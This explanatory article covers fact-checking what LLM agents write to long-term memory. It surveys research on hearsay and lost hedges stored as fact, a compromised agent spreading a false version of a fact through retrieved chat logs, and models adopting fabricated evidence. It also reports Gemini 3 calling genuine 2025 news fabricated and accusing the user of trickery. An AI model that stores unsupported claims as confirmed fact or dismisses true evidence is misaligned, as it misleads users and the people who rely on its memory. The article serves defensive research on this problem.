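# Checking what AI agents write to memory: fact-checking tools and the limits of a model's own judgement

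## How false notes get into an agent's memory

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work towards a goal over many steps. It plans, calls tools such as a web search or a calendar, reads the results and plans again. The model itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It has only what it learned in training and its prompt, the text it receives as input. Developers therefore give agents a long-term memory, a store of short written notes outside the model, and software copies the relevant notes into later prompts.

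When an agent reads a note from memory, the conversation behind it is usually no longer in the prompt. If the note is false, nothing in the prompt marks it as false, and the agent plans and acts on it as if it were true. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) traces a class of agent errors to this use of memory without validation. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as sound. One remedy is to check a note before storing it, and many of the techniques for doing so come from tools that researchers built to fact-check chatbots' answers.

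### From conversation to stored note

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for memory systems, sorts notes about a user into persona notes (identity, habits, tastes), event notes (experiences and plans) and relationship notes. Agents that carry out work also store procedures and facts about the world. Hermes, a personal agent audited in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), keeps user records, general memories and skill files, which hold instructions for repeating a task.

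The write path, the route by which information enters an agent's memory, begins when a user types something, a tool returns a page, or another agent sends a message. A model reads this text and extracts one or more short statements, each called a candidate memory until it is stored. An admission gate can then decide whether to store each candidate. Without a gate, every candidate is stored. Storing a candidate sometimes involves merging it with older notes or overwriting one of them. When a request comes in, perhaps weeks later, software finds the stored notes closest to it in meaning and adds their text to the prompt.

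*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example from mem0, a widely cited memory product. A user complains about a broken coffee machine and mentions in passing that Alice "made admin last Friday". The stored note reads "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." It replaces the relative date with a calendar date and leaves out both the complaint and any sign that the source was a single offhand remark.

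### How the content goes wrong

The model that writes the notes can get them wrong even when everyone in the conversation was right. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user has reconsidered an old dislike of parrots and become fascinated by them, but the extracted note reads "Dislikes parrots". Additions are harder to spot than reversals. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found a note recording that Sharon Brown was actively building a sports academy and that her social network supported the effort. The conversation had established only that she aspired to set one up and that her network was supportive in general. The model had turned her aspiration into current activity and linked the support to the academy.

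In other cases, the writer model accurately copies text that was already false. A user may give the wrong year for an operation, a shop's web page may list last season's price, or another agent may pass on a figure it made up. The false text can also come from the assistant itself. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user thanks it but mentions Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found the same pattern in the memories of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

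*Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact* is one developer's first-hand account, by חן, and includes the database rows. In April 2026 the developer asked a home-built agent about Claude Mythos, a restricted-access model from Anthropic. Sonnet, another Anthropic model, answered that Mythos was folklore and did not exist. The agent's summarising step turned that answer into three notes labelled "fact". Four days later, in a new session, the agent repeated the claim and listed those notes when the developer challenged it. The error came from Sonnet's answer, which the summariser had recorded accurately.

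A note can also mislead because it leaves out a qualification. A user who says "I am working at Corvida" may mean that the job is temporary, but the note "The user works at Corvida" loses that hint. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave three models matched pairs of statements that differed only in this verb form. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the "am working" form to the "works" form and left the matching plain statement alone; the reverse never happened. In a separate test, mem0 removed the words "for now" from 91 of 128 notes. The loss is hard to catch because such notes are still true on the day they are written.

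Repeated merging seems to make this worse. Liu and Zhao followed notes through several rounds of rewriting and counted how many had drifted in their timing or in their status as planned, uncertain or done. With Gemma as the writer model, the share with drifted timing rose from 8% at extraction to 70% by the fourth round, and the share with drifted status rose from 16% to 78%. With Qwen, both shares passed 90%. They treat the trend as descriptive because the set of notes and the writers' settings also changed between rounds.

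### Hearsay stored as fact

Kwon tested directly whether doubt is lost in Zep, a hosted memory store that arranges facts in a graph. The test claimed that each of twelve invented people had administrator rights. Zep stored the claim as plain fact in 11 of 12 cases when it was worded as "rumor has it". When the claim was attributed to somebody, Zep dropped the attribution in all 12. It never turned "probably" into plain fact. Zep also kept the original turn of conversation, so the original wording was still stored alongside the more confident version.

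Kwon also reports that mem0 and a second product, LangMem, each turned all five phrasings of a remark about Alice into a confident record, and that mem0 did so for at least four of the five with each of four different extraction models. The paper concludes more from these figures than they support, because the five sentences are casual (one is "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday") but contain no hedge such as "perhaps" or "I think". The records left out the fact that the claim was only something a user had said. The Zep test is better evidence that actual hedges get lost, but it covers only one product and twelve names.

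The wording of a note matters because the later agent acts on it. Kwon placed the false claim that Alice was an administrator in the prompt of an agent that controls access to files. When the claim was stated flatly, all five models tested wrongly granted access 81% of the time. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference on four of them. Adding "probably" reduced wrongful grants to zero on the two Claude models and to 24–40% on the other three, while "reportedly" hardly helped on any model. At least for these models, keeping the doubt in a stored note is more useful than keeping the name of the speaker.

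The instruction given to the writer model is part of the cause. Kwon's default version asks for durable facts in short standalone statements that a later agent can rely on. Telling the model to preserve hedges as well cut wrongful grants based on hedged hearsay from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted correctly on statements that were confident to begin with. This evidence comes from one independent researcher's tests on invented scenarios. It shows that the mechanism exists in real products, but not how often it operates in ordinary use.

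A note can also be true when it is written and become false later, which a check at the time of writing cannot prevent. In the same paper, Kwon built scenarios in which Alice became an administrator and later lost the role. When the session mentioned the loss, both mem0 and LangMem recorded it, and the agent granted nothing improperly in 16 requests per product. When she lost the role outside the session, both kept the old promotion as a settled fact, and the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0's note and 75% with LangMem's.

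### How often extraction goes wrong

The broadest measurements come from Chen and colleagues. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to help script the lives of 20 fictional users, then generated about 30,000 rounds of dialogue and a reference list of about 15,000 notes that a good system should extract. Human annotators reviewed 700 of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct. The researchers then ran commercial and open-source memory systems on the dialogues and had GPT-4o score each extracted note against the dialogue.

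On the shorter version of the test, four of the five systems scored between 59.6% and 61.9% for accuracy, and the fifth, Memobase, scored 32.3%. On the longer version, padded with irrelevant chat, no system scored above 46.1%. The judge gives half credit to a note that mixes supported and unsupported content, so a score of 60% could mean that anywhere from 40% to 80% of notes contain something unsupported. The share is 40% if every faulty note is wholly wrong and 80% if every faulty note gets half credit.

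A direct count gives a lower figure. Liu and Zhao labelled 391 unedited notes, about half of them drawn from the HaluMem dialogues, and found 78 (20%) unsupported or contradicted. Two models did the labelling, and a third settled disagreements. They could consult earlier conversations as well as the passages the writer had cited, which may partly explain the lower figure.

Chen and colleagues also planted false remarks by the assistant that the user never confirmed, like the one about Mark, and measured how many each system kept out of its store. Memobase ignored 81% of them and MemOS only 45%, but MemOS captured 74% of the notes on the reference list, against 15% for Memobase. The most extreme result was Mem0's on the longer test, where it ignored 88% of the planted falsehoods and captured 3% of the reference notes. A system that stores almost nothing will store few falsehoods, so the share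 it ignores is a poor measure of quality on its own.

Reported scores for newer systems are far better. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) gives an accuracy of 94.7% for its method, and *MemReader* (2026) gives 95.7% for one of its models. These are the developers' own figures, and scores on this benchmark are hard to compare across papers. The best recall in *TRUSTMEM*'s (2026) comparison, for example, is 56.7%, well below the 74% that Chen and colleagues had already measured for MemOS. The 2025 numbers describe particular products at a particular time, but they show that a memory system in commercial use can write a great many notes that its source does not support.

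### Faithful and factual

"Is this note right?" can mean two things. A note is faithful if the conversation, document or tool output behind it supports it. A note is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the source said. Suppose a user tells an agent when her lease ends:

| The user's statement | The lease itself | The note | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 30 June | 30 June | Yes | Yes |
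| 30 June (she misremembers) | 31 May | 30 June | Yes | No |
| 30 June (she misremembers) | 31 May | 31 May | No | Yes |
| 30 June | 30 June | 30 July | No | No |

The two properties require different evidence, meaning the text, data or program output used to check a claim. A checker can tell whether a note is faithful by comparing it with the conversation, but needs an outside source, here the lease, to tell whether it is factual. Chen and colleagues' accuracy score measures only faithfulness, because their instructions forbid the judge to use outside knowledge. The Mythos notes would have received full marks on such a test because the conversation did contain the denial, though a web search might have shown that the notes were false. For private facts, such as when this tenant's lease ends, there is no web page to consult, so a check can often ensure only that the note is faithful.

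The note "The user says that her lease ends on 30 June" is true even when the date is wrong, because it records only what she said. It is therefore worth recording where a memory came from (its provenance), although Kwon's results on "a user states" suggest that a later agent may ignore the attribution and act on the date anyway. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that loss of provenance was the sharpest systematic failure in the memory systems it examined, and that the losses grew as systems compressed their notes more heavily.

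The usual test of whether a text supports a claim is entailment, which means that if the text is true, the claim must be true too. "My lease ends on 30 June" entails "The user's lease ends in June". It does not entail "The user is moving out in June", since she may renew. "I think my lease ends in June" does not entail "The user's lease ends in June", so a strict entailment test should catch a note that drops the "I think". Entailment only checks a note against its source, so a faithful note can still be false if the source is wrong.

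### Counting a gate's mistakes

A gate can err by admitting a bad note or rejecting a good one. Suppose the source supports eight of ten candidate notes, roughly the proportion that Liu and Zhao found. If the gate admits six of the eight good notes and one of the two bad ones, the store receives seven notes.

| Measure | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-admission rate | Bad candidates that the gate admits: 1 of 2 | 50% |
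| Wrongful-rejection rate | Good candidates that the gate turns away: 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Contamination rate | Stored notes that are bad: 1 of 7 | 14% |
| Precision | Stored notes that are good: 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Recall | Good candidates that reach the store: 6 of 8 | 75% |

"Bad" here means unsupported. The same arithmetic works for "false", but a published rate means little unless the reader knows whether its judge checked for support or for truth.

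The false-admission rate and the wrongful-rejection rate describe the gate. The contamination rate depends also on what arrives at it. If *b* is the share of candidates that are bad, *f* the false-admission rate and *w* the wrongful-rejection rate, then

contamination = *bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)).

With *b* at 20%, this gives the 14% in the table, compared with 20% with no gate, but the gate also rejects a quarter of the good notes. If half of the candidates were bad, the same gate would produce a store with 40% bad notes. A clean store may therefore be due more to a writer model that produces few bad notes than to a good gate.

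Distorted notes and missing notes can both make a model fail far more often. Liu and Zhao gave models questions with the correct note, a distorted version of it, or no note. Compared with the correct note, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. Leaving the note out raised it by 93 to more than 99 points, but the questions were chosen because they needed that information.

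The meaning of precision and recall depends on the target. The table treats good notes as the target, but work on fact-checking often uses false claims instead. By that convention, the gate above has a recall of 50% (it caught one of the two bad candidates) and a precision of 33% (one of the three it rejected was bad). Chen and colleagues measure recall against the full reference list, so they also penalise a system for notes that its writer model never proposed to a gate.

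## Why a model's own knowledge is a poor judge of evidence

The simplest admission gate is a single prompt that shows a language model a candidate memory and asks whether it is true. The model can answer only from its own knowledge, which it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can also put evidence in the prompt, such as a web page, but the model must then decide whether to trust the page, and it has to base that decision mostly on its own knowledge and how the page reads.

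### What the model has to go on

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Later training rewards answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic tests. A true statement is often the best prediction because many writers have repeated it, but a common error or a plausible invented detail can also be a good prediction.

Even recent models have gaps in their knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual questions to estimate how much a model knows, GPT-5.1 scored 68.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 68.2%. Models' knowledge is also dated, because their training data ends at some date. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that models treat all their training data as if it came from the same moment. A model may have learned both an old fact and its replacement, and which one appears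 in an answer is then a matter of chance.

Models differ widely in how they handle questions about events after their knowledge cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for that cutoff by asking models about dated events. Gemini 2.5-Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions about events after its cutoff, while the much smaller Gemma 3-4B declined only 13%. A model trained before the boxer George Foreman died in March 2025 may reply that he is still alive if asked when he died.

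A model also cannot inspect where a passage came from. Its prompt is one long text, in which a bank's letter and a word-for-word forgery look identical. The surrounding software may add a label such as "from the user's bank", but a forger can write the same label because it is also text. The model therefore ends up judging authenticity by what it can notice, which is whether the passage is coherent, resembles writing of its kind and agrees with what the model learned in training.

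### Adopting a false answer

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily models take up a false statement. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts from Wikipedia with false alternatives. For example, one item pairs Kenny Lofton's real sport, baseball, with football. They put each question to three small open models in four ways and recorded how often each model gave the false answer.

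| What the prompt contained | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| The false answer, merely stated | 47.7% | 75.7% | 96.0% |
| Fabricated evidence written by the same model | 87.1% | 90.6% | 96.7% |
| Fabricated evidence written by GPT-4 | 95.3% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

Fabricated evidence, which Ju and colleagues emphasize, made a large difference to Vicuna. But most of the rise for Llama came from stating the false answer without any support, and Gemma's rate was already 96% at that point. On a second dataset, zsRE, Llama's rate was slightly lower with evidence it had written itself (85.9%) than with the unsupported statement (87.4%).

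These models' own knowledge gave them limited protection. Llama gave the true answer to only 46.6% of the CounterFact questions when it saw the question alone. When the prompt stated the false answer, Llama scored 75.7% for false answers and 37.8% for true ones. These add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted as both, and a reply that mentions both answers doesn't necessarily endorse the false one.

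A further experiment by Ju and colleagues is closer to the problem of memory. They had five agents discuss a fact over three rounds, with one agent compromised so that it argued for a false version. They split the chat logs into one piece per agent per round and stored them among the logs of many unrelated discussions. Later, they asked an ordinary agent about the fact, giving it retrieved pieces of the logs but not the full discussion. Across the three models, the agents gave the false answer in 27.0% to 50.7% of CounterFact cases, depending on the model and the number of pieces retrieved. The system had stored the logs unedited and unchecked, so the result shows what can happen without a gate to screen what enters memory.

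In the same paper, Ju and colleagues suggest screening agents' exchanges with FacTool, a 2023 program that splits a text into claims and checks each one against outside evidence such as search results. "Guardian" agents would watch a conversation, run tools of this kind on what the other agents assert, and step in to correct errors. Ju and colleagues also suggest prompts that tell agents to evaluate outside information critically. They did not test either idea.

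The experiments show that the models tested do not reject a false answer in their prompt without being asked to check it, even when they would otherwise answer correctly. They do not show how well a model would check statements before they are written to memory, because the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024 and the task was to answer a question. A model may repeat an answer from its prompt because it infers that the user wants this, and it might reject the same statement if asked to judge it.

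### Own knowledge against a document

Larger models resist false information more, but far from reliably. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news stories and facts from Wikipedia, each with a document containing the answer. They first asked six models each question without the document. Then they altered the answer in the document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and asked again, showing the models the altered version.

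When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus, the best performer, did so 31.3% of the time. The six models made the reverse error, keeping their own wrong answer when the document was right, in only 4% to 7% of cases. Some of this imbalance is due to the prompt, which told the models to use the retrieved text to answer. A looser prompt that also invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement made it follow the document less often.

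Two things made a model more likely to reject a document's answer. The first was a large gap between that answer and the model's own. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation without a document, GPT-4o said 20 mg (the reference answer is 30 mg). It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya". Subtle errors are therefore the most likely to get through, and the errors that writer models introduce into notes, such as recording a plan as an activity, tend to be subtle.

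Models also adopted a document's answer less often when they had assigned more probability to their own. A rise of ten percentage points in that probability cut the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly reports that models followed a conflicting document less often when the subject was more popular. A model's own knowledge therefore offers some protection for well-known facts, but almost none for facts it learned nothing about in training, such as when a particular tenant's lease ends.

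A model that ignored documents would not be misled by false ones, but it would get most of the questions in this test wrong. Without a document, GPT-4o answered only 46.7% correctly, and only 8.8% on recent news. A correct document raised those figures to 94.1% and 97.1%.

Wu and colleagues used the model's confidence to choose between its own answer and the document's. Their program asked each question with and without the document, ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, and kept the higher-ranked answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of cases in which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. That is a net benefit on a test like this one, where most documents contain errors by design. Where nearly all documents are correct,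 the extra rejections could cause more errors than the method prevents.

Adding documents also had mixed effects. With four more related documents in the prompt, GPT-4o followed the false document in 38% of cases, down from 58%. Claude Opus's rate fell only from 29% to 24%, and it became less likely to use a correct document when its own answer was wrong (78% of cases, down from 90%).

### Rejecting evidence that is correct

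A model can also wrongly dismiss true evidence because it contradicts what the model learned in training. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), for example, reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before Google released it on 18 November 2025. The model insisted that the year was still 2024. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, and it replied that they were fabricated and that he was trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date once it could search.

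Gemini 3 Pro made a similar, subtler error when a writer used it to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. In its summarised reasoning, quoted in the forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" because it was set in 2025. Sonnet's claim that Claude Mythos was folklore, which the developer's agent then stored as fact, may have had the same cause. These anecdotes don't show how often the error occurs.

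If an admission gate treats a claim as false because the model has no record of it, the gate will reject many of the most useful candidates for memory. An agent needs to remember things like a user's new job, a change of government or a product released last month, because the model did not learn them in training.

The wording of a request can affect whether a model wrongly trusts a document or wrongly rejects it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, when a document contradicted a model's own knowledge within a single turn, recent versions of Claude and Gemini followed the document in 94.2% and 97.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 98.2%. When a different prompt framed the question as one about the model's own knowledge, Gemini followed the document in only 11.8% of cases. Neither prompt gave the model a way to find out which answer was correct.

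### How models weigh sources

People comparing conflicting accounts often ask who wrote each one and how the writer knows. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether models respond to similar cues. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real web pages on each side. A model then read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose. They measured how convincing a paragraph was by the share of these pairings it won.

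Relevance to the question mattered most. A paragraph won substantially more contests when it began with the sentence "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone made no difference or did slight harm. The models also reported poorly on what swayed them: when Wan and colleagues showed a model a single paragraph and asked it to rate how convincing the paragraph was from 1 to 5, the ratings barely matched how often that paragraph won. A gate that asks a model to score the quality of evidence may therefore get a score that poorly predicts how the same model would use that evidence.

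These models dated from 2023, and the experiment gave them no web addresses or dates, so they could judge only by the text itself. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of adding source labels. It gave 13 open models two tables that described the same invented person, place or product but differed in one detail. It attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer. Every name and fact was fictional, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge of them.

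The models ranked sources in much the same order, with government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This order is a sensible default when nothing else separates two accounts, but it would be a bad rule for many facts in a personal agent's memory, because the user is the best authority on them.

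Repetition reversed this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues pasted the social media user's table into the prompt twice under the same username, all 13 models switched to it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When they instead listed two different users above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government. Repeating the text thus swayed the models more than attributing it to more people. A memory store can easily produce such copies, since an agent may save the same false claim in several notes and retrieve them together. Repetition may also have contributed to the results of the chat-log experiment, where Vicuna and Gemma gave false answers more often when more pieces of the discussion were retrieved.

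Schuster and colleagues also offered the models a third answer, that the question could not be answered. This was a reasonable choice because the two tables were equally plausible, but nine of the 13 models gave it a probability below 13% even with the source labels. All the tests asked for an immediate choice with no written reasoning, and none of the models was a leading commercial one.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, with evidence that contained a detectable flaw. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a figure, such as how many customers a company retains, and then produced its own estimate. One source, an analyst, disagreed with the other three. Depending on the version of the chat, the analyst gave no support for the claim, a plausible description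 of the method, that description plus valid statistics, or statistics that could not be right. One impossible version gave a 95% confidence interval (a range expressing an estimate's uncertainty) of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 observations, but an interval that narrow would require millions.

When asked to review the analyst's claim by itself, four of the six models identified the impossible interval every time, and the other two did so in at least 95% of cases. They missed subtler flaws more often. Every model failed to identify an impossible figure from a marketing experiment in at least 77% of its reviews. The models also found something to criticise in every valid claim they reviewed, so a gate that rejected any criticised note would have stored nothing.

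In the group chat, the models mostly didn't use even their ability to spot the narrow interval. Valid statistics moved their estimates closer to the analyst's figure than the method description alone did, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that extra effect. In the customer-retention scenario, the three Claude models questioned the impossible statistics in their written reasoning in only 15% to 29% of cases. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight.

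Pradhan and Goley suggest that training explains the pattern. In published writing, the vocabulary of careful method usually appears alongside careful work, and the reported numbers are nearly always consistent with one another. A model therefore gets plenty of practice recognising the vocabulary but very little catching numbers that cannot be right. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. Technical vocabulary often swayed the models, but when the analyst described a real statistical procedure that did not suit the task, the description had almost no influence.

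Newer models can name quite specific flaws when they review a claim in isolation, and the models Schuster and colleagues tested responded to source labels in a mostly sensible order. But models still usually follow whatever the document says, at rates of 94% or more in the single-turn conflicts described above. The experiments differ too much in design to show a trend since 2024. The models Wan and colleagues tested largely ignored scientific references, while those Pradhan and Goley tested gave a lot of weight to a plausible description of method. That much weight isn't justified, because a language model can write a convincing description in seconds.

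### Telling the model to be critical

Pradhan and Goley tested three prompt warnings as a remedy. A general one told the model to "think carefully and critically evaluate all sources". A more specific one told it to check that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that were not. The third was a checklist naming the errors the researchers had planted, such as confidence intervals that are too narrow. They included it to find the upper limit of what a prompt could do, since nobody writing a prompt for real use would know the errors in advance.

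The general warning didn't help, and for most models it slightly increased the analyst's influence. The table shows the effect of the other two prompts. A score of 0 means the model's estimate matched the average of the opposing sources, and 1 means it matched the analyst's. The scores with prompts are the starting scores plus the changes Pradhan and Goley reported.

| Model | No warning: impossible / valid statistics | "Verify the statistics": impossible / valid | Checklist: impossible / valid |
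|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

Specific instructions can help models, or at least the strongest ones, distinguish somewhat better between valid and impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley conclude instead that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because every model that came to trust the impossible statistics less also came to trust the valid ones less. However, while Opus 4.5 barely distinguished the two kinds without a warning, the instruction to verify them cut the influence of the impossible ones by 0.24 and of the valid ones by only 0.05. The checklist widened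 the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, though in Haiku, Qwen and OLMo this happened because trust in the valid ones rose. It also led Opus and Sonnet to give sound evidence much less weight than before.

Prompts about source credibility have also helped only partly. Schuster and colleagues told their models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the original ranking of sources. Extra training worked better. The researchers retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a credibility prompt, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. They note that deleting the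 duplicates would also have worked in a setting as simple as theirs.

In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before using them to revise its answers. The score of gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19, which is too small a change to mean much. A model's confidence after reading the evidence may also be a poor basis for a gate, because *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that this confidence did not properly reflect whether the evidence was reliable.

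The same limit applies to Ju and colleagues' suggestion to tell agents to evaluate outside information critically. A warning is worth adding to an admission gate only if it lowers the false-admission rate by more than it raises the wrongful-rejection rate, and a general appeal to be careful does not appear to do that. The instructions that did help named a flaw the model could find in the text. Most false memories contain no such flaw. For example, a note with the wrong end date for a lease reads just like one with the right date.

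## What self-checks can and cannot catch

In a self-check, a model judges a claim without outside evidence. The crudest version is a single yes-or-no prompt, and researchers have developed others that make fuller use of the model's knowledge. Self-checks are easy to add to an admission gate because they need only more model calls. They catch many details that a model invents on the spot, but they usually miss falsehoods that it learned in training.

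### Three kinds of self-check

Suppose an agent proposes to store the false note "Kenny Lofton played professional football" (his sport was baseball). The simplest self-check shows a model the claim and asks for a verdict with its reasoning, and sometimes a confidence from 0 to 100. The model might recall that Lofton was an outfielder for Cleveland, notice the conflict and answer "false". FacTool's developers compared their tool against prompts like this. Writing out the reasoning helps, although the model still draws on the same knowledge. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that written reasoning raised the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini on graduate-level science questions by about 7 percentage points.

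Another method uses the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model a question, a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text before it writes anything, and software can read these probabilities. If the model assigned 0.12 to "(A)" and 0.88 to "(B)" for the football claim, the claim's score would be 0.12, and a gate that stored only claims scoring above 0.5 would reject it. Some commercial providers do not reveal these probabilities.

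*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead compares repeated answers. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different passages. The program takes a passage that a model has written and generates 20 more from the same prompt. It then uses a model to judge whether each new passage supports a given sentence in the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the score is the average. If 17 new passages about Lofton did not support the football claim, two did and one reply was unusable, the score would be (17 + 0.5) / 20 = 0.875, which suggests that the claim was invented. The method assumes that facts will recur across the passages if the model has reliable information about the subject, and that invented details will vary.

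SelfCheckGPT checks text that the model wrote, whereas a candidate memory may have come from a user or a web page. A gate would have to turn the memory into a question, such as "What sport did Kenny Lofton play?" It would also have to keep the conversation out of the prompt while sampling, or all 20 answers might copy the claim.

### What the early tests found

When Kadavath and colleagues' largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, gave one of its own answers a probability above 50% of being true, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. However, when the prompt contained no worked examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50% whatever the answer. (A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%.) Adding worked examples improved calibration. On short questions, it also helped to show the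 model several of its own answers before it judged one of them.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators found that 73% of the sentences were at least partly inaccurate. The best version of SelfCheckGPT identified accurate sentences with 67% precision, averaged across levels of recall, compared with 27% for random picking. The paper gives more prominence to its 93% precision for inaccurate sentences, but random picking would score 73% on that task. The 67% figure matters more for a gate, which stores the sentences it classifies as accurate. Comparing each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, instead of with the 20 samples, raised the precision for accurate sentences from 67% to 73%.

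### Verdicts without evidence

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured the two errors a gate can make. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia, and made false versions by changing a number or swapping a name. Three small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) accepted or rejected each claim without seeing any evidence. The last column below applies the earlier contamination formula to the models' error rates, assuming that 20% of candidates are false.

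| What was changed | Rule for accepting a claim | False-admission rate | Wrongful-rejection rate | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Two of three models accept | 43% | 42% | 16% |
| Number | All three accept | 20% | 73% | 16% |
| Name | Two of three models accept | 12% | 36% | 4% |
| Name | All three accept | 4% | 61% | 2% |

The models were much better at detecting wrong names than wrong numbers. For numbers, requiring all three models to agree would not have lowered the share of false notes in the store, because it would have rejected true and false notes at about the same rate. When the same models were given a trusted reference text, they made no errors on either set. This is a best case, because the false claims were small edits that the reference directly contradicted.

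Larger models also accepted many false claims. On a set of scientific claims, a majority vote of three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 44 of 190 false ones. After the models read the abstract of the relevant paper for each accepted claim, only two of those 44 were still accepted.

### Why agreement is not truth

Repeated sampling is good at catching random errors. A model that has not learned when a bridge opened may write 1931 in one answer and 1947 in the next, and the disagreement shows that it is guessing. But if the model learned a wrong date in training, it will tend to write that date every time. Sonnet's claim that Claude Mythos did not exist may have been this kind of error, in which case more samples would have repeated the claim.

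A short calculation shows how little repetition can add. Suppose a gate averages *K* scores for each claim. Let σ² be the variance of each score's error, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two scores across many claims. The variance of the sum is made up of *K* variances of σ² and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *K*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*].

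With five independent scores, *r* is 0 and the variance of their average falls to 0.2σ². With *r* = 0.8, it falls only to σ²(0.8 + 0.2/5) = 0.84σ², which is about as good as 1.2 independent scores. Even an unlimited number of samples could not bring it below 0.8σ². The formula leaves out any bias that the scores share. If a model rates every claim 0.1 too high, the average will also be 0.1 too high, however many ratings it includes.

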